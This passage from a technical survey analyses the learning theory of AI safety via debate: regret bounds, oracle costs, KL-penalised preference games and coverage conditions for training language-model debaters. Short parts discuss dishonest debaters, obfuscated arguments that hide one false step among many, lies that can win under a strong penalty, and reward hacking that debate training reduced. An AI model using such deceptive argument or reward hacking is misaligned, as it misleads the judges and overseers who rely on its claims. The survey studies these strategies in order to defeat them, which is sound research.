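1. The learner makes S = T log(T/δ) perturbed calls. Each returns the rule with the highest total so far, including the noise.
2. It forms an average rule, which applies one of these S rules at random.
3. It finds a mixed strategy that the average rule leaves unchanged, and plays it.

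For example, if half the rules replace rock with paper and the other half replace paper with rock, an even mix of rock and paper stays the same. Following the rules then earns as much as ignoring them, so if the learner has chosen its rules well, no single rule could have helped much. Step 3 would normally involve all N moves, but S rules mention at most 2S moves, so a linear program of that size is enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, both kinds of regret are of order √(T ln N).

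There are N² + N rules, and each needs its own random number. With messages of 100 tokens, 430,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the learner calls the oracle about 7.6 million times per round, or 3 × 10¹² times in total. Each call searches about 10⁹⁴⁰ rules, but the theorem counts it as one unit of time. The oracle also needs the rating the judge would have given every message against every past opposing message, which is far more than outcome feedback provides.

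Low external regret is enough for debate because it leads to a Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game. The stronger guarantee, low internal regret, matters in games where the players' interests partly coincide, but the usual conversion to an equilibrium multiplies the regret by the number of moves, N. Chen and colleagues reduce this factor to r, but only in a special game where r moves earn close to the full reward whatever the opponent does and all the others earn at most ε, so the opponent's choice hardly matters.

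### Debates with added randomness

Chen and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps language models debate. The debaters and the judge were all gpt-3.5-turbo-16k, an OpenAI model from 2023. They used 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Only the debaters could see the passage, so the judge had to rely on their arguments and quotations.

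A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, which served as the debaters' reward, and either asked for another round or voted. A final 50–50 split or an unreadable verdict counted as no answer. The experiment had four conditions:

- **Control:** The debaters always chose the likeliest next token.
- **Reward noise:** Each debater saw the judge's probabilities with separate random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
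- **Debater sampling:** The debaters drew their tokens at random, at a temperature of 0.8.
- **Combined:** The debaters used both kinds of randomness.

The judge chose the correct answer more often in all three noisy conditions than in the control, and most often in the combined one. For that condition, one-tailed tests gave p = 0.045 for the increase in correct answers and p = 0.035 for the decrease in missing answers. With 100 questions per condition, p = 0.045 corresponds to a difference of about 10 to 12 questions. The evidence is weak, because a standard correction for comparing three conditions with one control would require p below about 0.017.

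The experiment's setup is also very different from the theorem's. The debaters did not learn from one debate to the next, and nothing computed a best reply to past opponents. Sampling tokens is mathematically the same as adding Gumbel noise to the model's scores and picking the token with the highest total, but those scores measure how likely a token is rather than its accumulated payoff. Randomness may have helped simply by breaking repetition. In one control debate, both debaters repeated the same quotation in each of the last three rounds.

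In *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, a talk about this work, Hazan called the algorithm "not yet practical" but thought the ideas behind it could improve debate. He suggested adding randomness to the judge's probabilities or the debaters' token scores.

### Games with infinitely many moves

If N is infinite, the √(T ln N) bound is useless, and an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each write down a whole number and the higher number wins. Against any mixed strategy, the opponent can choose a number high enough to win almost every time. Neither player can therefore guarantee any positive probability of winning, so the game has no value and no equilibrium.

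*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) shows that this is essentially the only obstacle when every payoff is 0 or 1. The payoff table of the number game is an infinite triangle, with wins on one side of the diagonal and losses on the other. The theorem covers games of finite VC dimension, in which all patterns of wins and losses can occur only on sets of opponent moves up to some fixed size. Such a game and all its subgames have a value exactly when the table contains no infinite triangle. Even then, the players may have no optimal strategies. If Bob tries to guess Alice's whole number, Alice can win with probability 0.999 by choosing uniformly at random among 1,000 numbers, but no strategy guarantees a win.

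Two measures of a function class describe how close a game comes to this obstacle. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who predicts the values of an unknown function in the class. For example, the class of functions that equal 1 at a single whole number and 0 everywhere else is infinite, but its dimension is 1, because a learner who always predicts 0 makes one mistake and then knows the function. For the 1,000 threshold functions from the discussion of the eluder dimension, the adversary can ask about the middle of the remaining range and declare every prediction wrong. Each mistake halves the range, so the dimension is 9. With thresholds at every whole number, the dimension is infinite.

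The threshold dimension is the size of the largest triangle, which is 1,000 for the 1,000 thresholds. The fat-threshold dimension extends this to payoffs between 0 and 1 by counting only triangles in which every entry on one side is at least ε higher than every entry on the other. If the higher number wins with probability 0.51 instead of 1, the payoffs differ by only 0.02, so at ε = 0.1 the largest triangle has a single entry and the dimension is 1. The Littlestone dimension has a similar extension, the sequential fat-shattering dimension.

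Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, used these measures to bound the number of oracle calls. (An ERM oracle finds the function that best fits given data, and in a game it acts as a best-response oracle.) Their oracle may be off by ε, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In a zero-sum game, their algorithm finds a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a constant times ε, using a number of calls of at most the order of the smaller of

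exp(Cs/ε²) and (1/ε)^(CI²m/ε⁵).

Here s is the sequential fat-shattering dimension and m is the fat-threshold dimension, both at scale ε/C for an unspecified constant C, and I depends on a real-valued version of the VC dimension.

The algorithm is a variant of the double oracle method, which is closely related to PSRO. Each player starts with a list of one strategy. Player one finds an approximate equilibrium of the game in which player two may use only the strategies on player two's list, then adds its own new strategies from that equilibrium to its list. Player two then does the same, and they continue until neither can change the value by more than ε. In the game of higher numbers, the lists could grow forever as the players add 1, then 2, then 3. If the dimensions are finite, the process must stop, because a long enough series of improvements would form too large a triangle.

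The theorem does not cover games in which both dimensions are infinite at the relevant scale, such as the game of higher numbers when the winner takes everything. It covers every finite game, but the bound is enormous even in the easiest cases. With s = 1, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³ calls, so the theorem is better evidence that double oracle methods eventually converge than that they converge quickly. Assos and colleagues consider exponential growth in the dimension unsurprising, given the result of Hazan and Koren. A class of N functions has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂ N, and √N is exponential in log₂ N.

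### When the oracle is a trained network

In practice, the oracle would be a neural network trained against a fixed opponent, and its reply would be only approximately best. Suppose player one uses a method with average regret ρ, and in each round player two's oracle returns a reply within ε of the best one:

V(μᵗ, νᵗ) ≤ min over ν′ of V(μᵗ, ν′) + ε.

Let v be player one's average payoff. A separate best reply in each round is at least as good for player two as one fixed reply to the average strategy μ̄, so v ≤ min V(μ̄, ν′) + ε. Player one's regret gives max V(μ′, ν̄) ≤ v + ρ. Subtracting the first minimum from the second maximum gives

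exploitability of (μ̄, ν̄) ≤ ρ + ε.

The oracle's error is therefore added only once, however many rounds there are. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the exploitability is at most 0.1.

Follow-the-perturbed-leader is more sensitive to oracle error. Its oracle maximises total payoffs, and the usual proof adds up the errors in those totals, so an error of δ in every total can raise the average regret by δ. A network that falls short by 0.01 per game has an error of 4,300 in the total after 430,000 rounds. To keep δ at 0.1, the average shortfall per game would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

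Both calculations assume a known limit on the error, but training does not provide one. Measuring how far a reply falls short of the best reply requires knowing the best reply, which is what the learner is trying to find. Testing the final strategies with trained attackers does not solve this, since the attackers' replies have unknown errors too.

The bounds also leave out the games needed to train each reply. In the combination lock from the tabular lower bound, the opponent's actions have no effect, so a single call to an exact oracle solves the game. A learner without the oracle needs on the order of Aᴴ/ε² episodes, which together would count as one call in the theorem. In a more typical case, if each reply took a million games to train, 430,000 rounds would take about 4 × 10¹¹ games per player.

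Theorists leave out the work each oracle call takes because it depends on the single-player problem that each opponent creates. Bounds for learning with features might help estimate that work, but they do not apply directly to replies against a mixture of past opponents. The player does not know which past opponent it is facing, though its earlier observations contain clues. So even in a Markov game, the current state does not determine how the opponent will behave, and the single-player problem has hidden information.

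## Whether the assumptions hold for games played in natural language

Theorists have proved sample bounds for one game played in text, though it lasts only one round. Two language models receive the same prompt, each writes a response, and a judge picks the better one. Rémi Munos, Michal Valko and others proposed training models this way in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Preference training usually gives each response a score, which rules out cyclic preferences. But if a third of the judges rank three answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can represent this cycle, but the game always has an equilibrium.

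### The preference game and its penalty

Let P(π₁ ≻ π₂) be the probability that the judge prefers a response from policy π₁ to one from π₂, averaged over prompts. Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before preference training. Player one maximises and player two minimises

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁, π₀) + β KL(π₂, π₀),

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, justify the penalty mainly by the limits of learned judges, which are accurate only for responses similar to their training data.

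The penalised game has a single equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy π*. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players favour better options without always choosing the best. The probability of a response a is proportional to

π₀(a) exp(P(a ≻ π*)/β).

Since P lies between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model.

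This equilibrium can be far from an equilibrium of the original game. Suppose the reference model writes an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts and otherwise an ordinary one, and the judge prefers the excellent answer 90% of the time. Both players would always write the excellent answer if there were no penalty, but with β = 0.1 they write it only 5% of the time. A rival who ignored the penalty could then win 88% of the comparisons, so the exploitability in the original game is 0.76. The exploitability falls to 0.20 with β = 0.05 and to practically zero with β = 0.02.

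More generally, suppose a rival's best reply uses a kind of response that the reference model produces with probability p. Switching to that kind of response incurs a penalty of β log(1/p). At the penalised equilibrium, the rival gains nothing overall by switching, so switching can raise its chance of winning by at most that penalty. The exploitability in the original game is therefore at most 2β log(1/p). If p is one in a million, this bound guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.1 only if β is below about 0.0036. The experiments in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* used β = 0.008.

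### How many comparisons a learner needs

One episode of this game consists of a prompt, two responses and a verdict. Ye and colleagues assume that the true preference function is among N candidates given to the learner. They do not need completeness, because the episode ends with the verdict. In each round, the main agent adopts the equilibrium policy of the candidate that best fits the data. A second policy, the enhancer, then searches for responses whose comparison with the main agent's is most uncertain. This resembles the division between main player and exploiter in Markov games, except that the enhancer targets uncertainty instead of weaknesses.

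After about d² log N/ε² comparisons, where d is an eluder-type measure of the class, at least one of the main agent's policies is within ε of the equilibrium value against any opponent. If both players use that policy, their exploitability in the penalised game is at most 2ε. The bound contains neither β nor the number of possible responses, so a hundred-token response does not by itself raise the number of comparisons needed. But the learner must compute an equilibrium over all responses and find the most uncertain opponent. In practice, Ye and colleagues approximate the enhancer by sampling four responses from the main agent and keeping the winner of a small tournament.

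Later results use the penalty to reduce the number of comparisons needed to reach a loss of ε from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε. The penalty gives each player's objective a rounded peak, so if the estimated preferences are wrong by a small amount e, the loss is proportional to e² instead of e. After n comparisons, e² is typically of order 1/n, and so is the loss.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, obtain this rate without deliberate exploration. Their learner compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference model, refits the preference function and moves to the new equilibrium. This works because no candidate equilibrium plays a response more than e^(1/β) times as often as the reference model does. The same factor appears in the bound of about e^(1/β) d log N/ε comparisons. For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, this is lower than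 Ye and colleagues' bound only if β is above about 0.1. At β = 0.008, the factor is about 2 × 10⁵⁴.

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a standard self-play method can need a number of samples exponential in 1/β, so the exponential growth is not just a result of a loose upper bound. The method samples responses from its current policy and updates the policy directly from the verdicts. In one of the paper's games, informative responses are so rare that a learner with fewer than about e^(1/(4β)) samples will probably make no useful progress. At β = 0.008, fewer than about 5 × 10¹² samples leave it with a constant error at least half the time.

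ENPO avoids the exponential factor by adding an explorer policy that seeks out poorly tested opponents. ENPO does not fit a separate preference model or compute an exact equilibrium.

Fast learning is also possible without a penalty in some settings. *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) shows that a player who sees the opponent's actions can keep its regret relative to the equilibrium value to order log² T over T rounds. But the constant depends on the payoff matrix, and the result concerns games small enough to write as a table. If the player sees only its own reward, regret of order √T is unavoidable even in some games where each player has two actions.

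### Learning from recorded comparisons

A fixed dataset must cover unilateral deviations, in which one player uses the equilibrium policy and the other may do anything. If every recorded debate is between two careful debaters, the learner cannot tell how a careful debater would do against a bluffer, and so cannot tell whether careful play is an equilibrium. Qiwen Cui and Simon Du showed in 2022 that some coverage condition of this kind is necessary in zero-sum games.

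Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, measure coverage through the function class. For a prompt x and responses a and b, let

D²(x, a, b) = max over g, h of (g(x, a, b) − h(x, a, b))² / average over the data of (g − h)²,

where g and h are candidate payoff functions. D² is large if two candidates can agree on the data and still disagree about this comparison. The coverage coefficient C is the largest average of D² over all unilateral deviations from the equilibrium.

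Ye and colleagues use a similar coefficient. Their learner is pessimistic, meaning that it judges each policy by the worst preference function that fits the data. Zhang and colleagues fit the payoffs by least squares and compute the equilibrium of the fitted game. The table compares the bounds, ignoring constants and further logarithms. It includes a result from *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) for preferences that depend on d known features of each response. That row assumes the best possible coverage of those features.

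| Result | Data | Comparisons | Factor from the penalty at β = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | New | d² log N/ε² | None |
| Wu and colleagues | New | e^(1/β) d log N/ε | 2 × 10⁵⁴ |
| Lee and colleagues | New | The smaller of d⁵/(βε) and d⁵/ε² | 125 in the first expression |
| Ye and colleagues | Fixed | C log N/ε² | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed | (1/β + 1/β³) C log N/ε | 2 million |

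Zhang and colleagues scale payoffs from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.1, their bound is lower than the one with 1/ε² only if the penalty strength β is above 0.5. With a penalty that strong, no response can become more than about 55 (e⁴) times as likely as under the reference model. An argument that the reference model produces once in a million attempts would still appear less than once in 18,000 attempts after training. So the fast rates help most when training changes the model little.

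### Why several turns are harder

The verdict in a single-round game directly measures what the learner needs to know, but in a debate the value of a message depends on the replies to it. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) extends the preference game to several steps, but each player controls its own sequence of states and only the reward depends on both players. Debaters share one transcript, so each message changes the position the opponent has to answer.

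Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, study games in which the players do affect each other's states. Both see the state, and the learner applies least-squares value iteration to recorded games, with a penalised matrix game at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and N candidate value functions, they bound the exploitability after n recorded games by about

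(H⁵/β + H⁹/β³) C log N/n.

For six steps, H⁹ is about 10 million.

The theorem also requires a condition that rearranges to 1/β + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²), where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. If the reference policy ever randomises between actions, α is at most 1/2, so log(1/α) is at least 0.69, which exceeds the limit of 1/4 even when H = 1. A reference policy that never randomises can meet the condition, but then the penalty for every other move is infinite and there is nothing to learn. The condition therefore needs correcting before the theorem can apply to language models.

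The penalty can also change who wins a debate. Suppose player one tells a lie that wins unless player two finds a refutation, which the reference model would write once in a million attempts. If Q(m) is player one's value after player two's message m, the value before that message is

−β log E[exp(−Q(m)/β)],

where m comes from the reference model. With β = 0.1 the lie is worth 0.998 to player one, because at equilibrium player two writes the refutation only 2% of the time. With β = 0.01 player two almost always writes it, and the lie is worth 0.14, all of which comes from the penalty that player two pays. Player two mostly refutes the lie only if the refutation's probability under the reference model exceeds about e^(−1/β). Even if honesty wins at every equilibrium of the original debate, it need not win at the penalised equilibrium.

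### Is the judge linear in a model's embeddings?

The final layer of a language model turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B. Reward models often compute a score as a weighted sum of these entries. If such a model judges the whole transcript, its score is exactly linear in its embedding of the transcript. A human judge's scores would not be exactly linear in an embedding, but embeddings capture much of what people notice in a text, including topic, tone and many kinds of error.

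Linearity does not require preferences to be transitive. Lee and colleagues model the probability that a beats b as

μ(φ(a)ᵀ Θ φ(b)),

where μ is an increasing function such as the logistic curve and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ, so that swapping the responses reverses the result. Two features are enough for a cycle. Place three responses at equal distances around a circle, use their coordinates as features, and let Θ have the entries 0, 1, −1 and 0. With the logistic curve, each response then beats the next one around the circle 70% of the time.

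The model needs a separate embedding for each response, though, and a judge that reads both together may notice a contradiction between them that no small matrix Θ can express. Fine distinctions also require large weights. A correct proof and a copy with one wrong sign may have nearly identical embeddings. If the embeddings are 0.01 apart and the judge accepts one proof with probability 95% and the other with 5%, a linear score needs weights with a norm of about 590. Lee and colleagues' bound grows with the inverse of the smallest slope of μ, and for the logistic curve this inverse grows exponentially with the permitted size of the weights. Even without that factor, d⁵/ε² is about 5 × 10²⁰ comparisons for 4,096 features and ε = 0.05.

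### Can a function class contain the value of a refutation?

For a single round, realizability requires only that some function in the class reproduce the judge's preferences. Ye and colleagues trained two kinds of preference model from Llama 3 8B on the same comparisons. On the reasoning questions in a standard benchmark, the model that compared responses directly was right 94.8% of the time, and the model that scored each response separately was right 87.8% of the time. On the benchmark's hard chat questions they were almost equal, at 65.2% and 65.0%. A more general class, such as direct comparison, can therefore fit some preferences much better, but neither class comes close to an exact fit everywhere.

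For a debate, the function class must contain the function that gives each position's value against a best response. To value a claim correctly, this function has to predict whether a refutation exists, which even a perfect copy of the judge does not do. Irving and colleagues showed that with optimal debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the set of problems solvable with polynomial memory. An exact value function for all such debates would have to solve those problems in a single evaluation. Complexity theorists generally believe that no network of polynomial size can do this.

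A weaker requirement may be enough if the opponent has limited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debate protocols in 2023 in which an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a dishonest one who uses exponentially more. A function class would then not need to contain unlimited reasoning to represent a good honest strategy. But the values of some other positions may still be hard to represent, and realizability for games also covers the values of the learner's poor intermediate policies.

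A remaining difficulty is that a position's value can depend heavily on which opponents are considered, as obfuscated arguments show. In such an argument, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and no realistic opponent can reliably find the wrong step without checking them all. An ideal opponent would win at once, but a realistic opponent who can check only one step would find the error once in 1,000 attempts.

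In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate to address this problem. One debater breaks the claim into parts and the other gives each part a probability, so the second debater doesn't have to locate the wrong step. Under a stability assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. The assumption excludes arguments whose conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in those probabilities. The result shows that such a strategy exists, but does not bound the number of debates needed to learn it.

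### Completeness from turn to turn

A debate may not need completeness, because only the judge is unknown. A learner could fit the judge and calculate all other values from it, as in the linear mixture model, if the calculation were feasible. With the penalty, the learner could estimate a backup by sampling messages from the reference model. But a message with probability as low as e^(−1/β) can noticeably change the result, and in the worst case, finding one takes about e^(1/β) samples at every position. That is about 22,000 samples for β = 0.1, which might be feasible in a short debate with few positions, and 2 × 10⁵⁴ for β = 0.008.

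A learner that stores values or policies in a network avoids much of this sampling, but again needs a form of completeness. Chen and colleagues require their class to contain the backup of any value function their algorithm may produce. This is weaker than requiring the backup of every function in the class, but hard to check in advance. A similar condition appears even in the single-round game when the learner fits policies directly. Nan and colleagues assume that their policy class contains the improved version of each of its policies, unless that policy is already close to equilibrium. Adding a policy to the class can break this condition, just as adding a function can break Bellman completeness.

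Large networks may approximately satisfy these conditions on the transcripts that come up in training, but, as with Deep CFR, a best response may lead to other transcripts.

### Rare but decisive arguments

Ye and colleagues doubt that fixed data can cover language games. They cite a report that preference training made responses, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 7 × 10¹⁰) times as probable as under the starting model. They also found an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two Gemma models, one of which might be used to collect data for the other. They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic cases.

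These figures compare the probabilities of exact texts, so they may overstate the problem. The coverage coefficient measures only how much the candidate functions can disagree about a new text after agreeing on the data. For a linear class with d features, well-chosen data can reduce D² to d for every response, even if no text appears twice. For embeddings with 4,096 entries, C could then be 4,096 instead of a number with hundreds of digits.

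But data with good coverage on average can still cover a decisive argument poorly. Suppose one feature distinguishes a certain kind of refutation and appears in only one recorded response in a million. Two candidates can then disagree completely about that refutation while their average squared disagreement on the data is only one in a million, so D² is about a million. With ε = 0.05, Ye and colleagues' formula for fixed data gives about 4 × 10⁸ log N comparisons, which is a large number but far smaller than the number of possible texts.

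Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, define coverage around the reference policy instead of the unknown equilibrium, which lets a learner estimate coverage before training. But their definition compares the probabilities of individual actions, so if the deviating player may choose any response, the coverage coefficient is at least the number of possible responses, about 10⁴⁷⁰ for 100 tokens. Their bound also contains a factor of e^(m/β) for m players.

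A learner that collects new debates can look for the missing arguments. Lee and colleagues suggest that sampling from several models at different temperatures might provide enough variety, and the explorer in ENPO targets weak spots directly. Both approaches work best when some model already makes the decisive argument occasionally, or makes similar arguments that help it find the decisive one. If that argument depends on an idea that none of the models ever produces, more samples will not reveal it.

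### Private knowledge and private reasoning

Language models often reason at length before they answer. This hidden reasoning makes a strategy easier to compute, but it does not add to the game's hidden information if it contains no outside information. The opponent and the judge respond only to the message, so one can average over the reasoning and describe the debater by the probability of each message after each transcript. Hidden reasoning therefore does not rule out a small hidden state, even if each debater writes 1,000 hidden tokens before speaking and there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible pieces of reasoning.

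Private evidence is different, because it can change what is true and what a debater can prove. The most favourable case has few possible facts, such as whether a machine is sound or faulty, and a judge whose verdict depends on little else. In self-play the learner sees both debaters' evidence, so the observations can reveal the hidden state immediately, which is the easiest kind of weakly revealing game. If the evidence is instead private documents in free text, there are as many hidden states as possible pairs of documents. A message then reveals different things about the documents depending on the opponent's strategy, as a bet does in poker, and none of the bounds for preference games covers this case.

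### Trained debaters and research agendas

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained language models to debate by self-play in 2024. Language-model judges answered reading-comprehension questions more accurately after the debaters' training. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not make the judge more accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from 2026, reports that debate also reduced behaviour that exploits flaws in the grading. Neither accuracy nor reward hacking measures how much a debater could gain by switching to a best response.

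Win rates in preference games can give a lower bound on exploitability. Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds with their online method and compared it with a model trained on fixed data, using a Llama-based preference model as the judge. The online model won 78% of the comparisons, 28 percentage points above an even match, so the fixed-data model's exploitability in the unpenalised game is at least twice that margin, or 0.56.

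A weaker penalty also helped in their experiments. Among three models trained on fixed data, the one with the weakest penalty beat the reference model 88% of the time, compared with 80% and 71% for the others. The fast bounds may therefore be least useful for the settings that work best in practice. Nan and colleagues report that a practical version of ENPO, applied to Llama 3 8B, outperformed existing methods on several benchmarks with the same amount of compute, so deliberate exploration seems to help empirically too.

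In 2025 Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute sketched an explicit safety argument for an AI research agent trained by debate. The learning problem is part of that argument. Its first claim is that the agent has become good at the debate game, and it requires training to come with guarantees about exploration. A bound on exploitability would support the first claim directly, but only if it covered the relevant opponents, including those who use rare arguments.

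Theorists who work on penalised games point out related gaps. Chen and colleagues list partially observable games and self-play methods for language models as future work. Chen and Zhang, whose results cover single-round games, propose extending them to Markov games and then to extensive-form games with hidden information.
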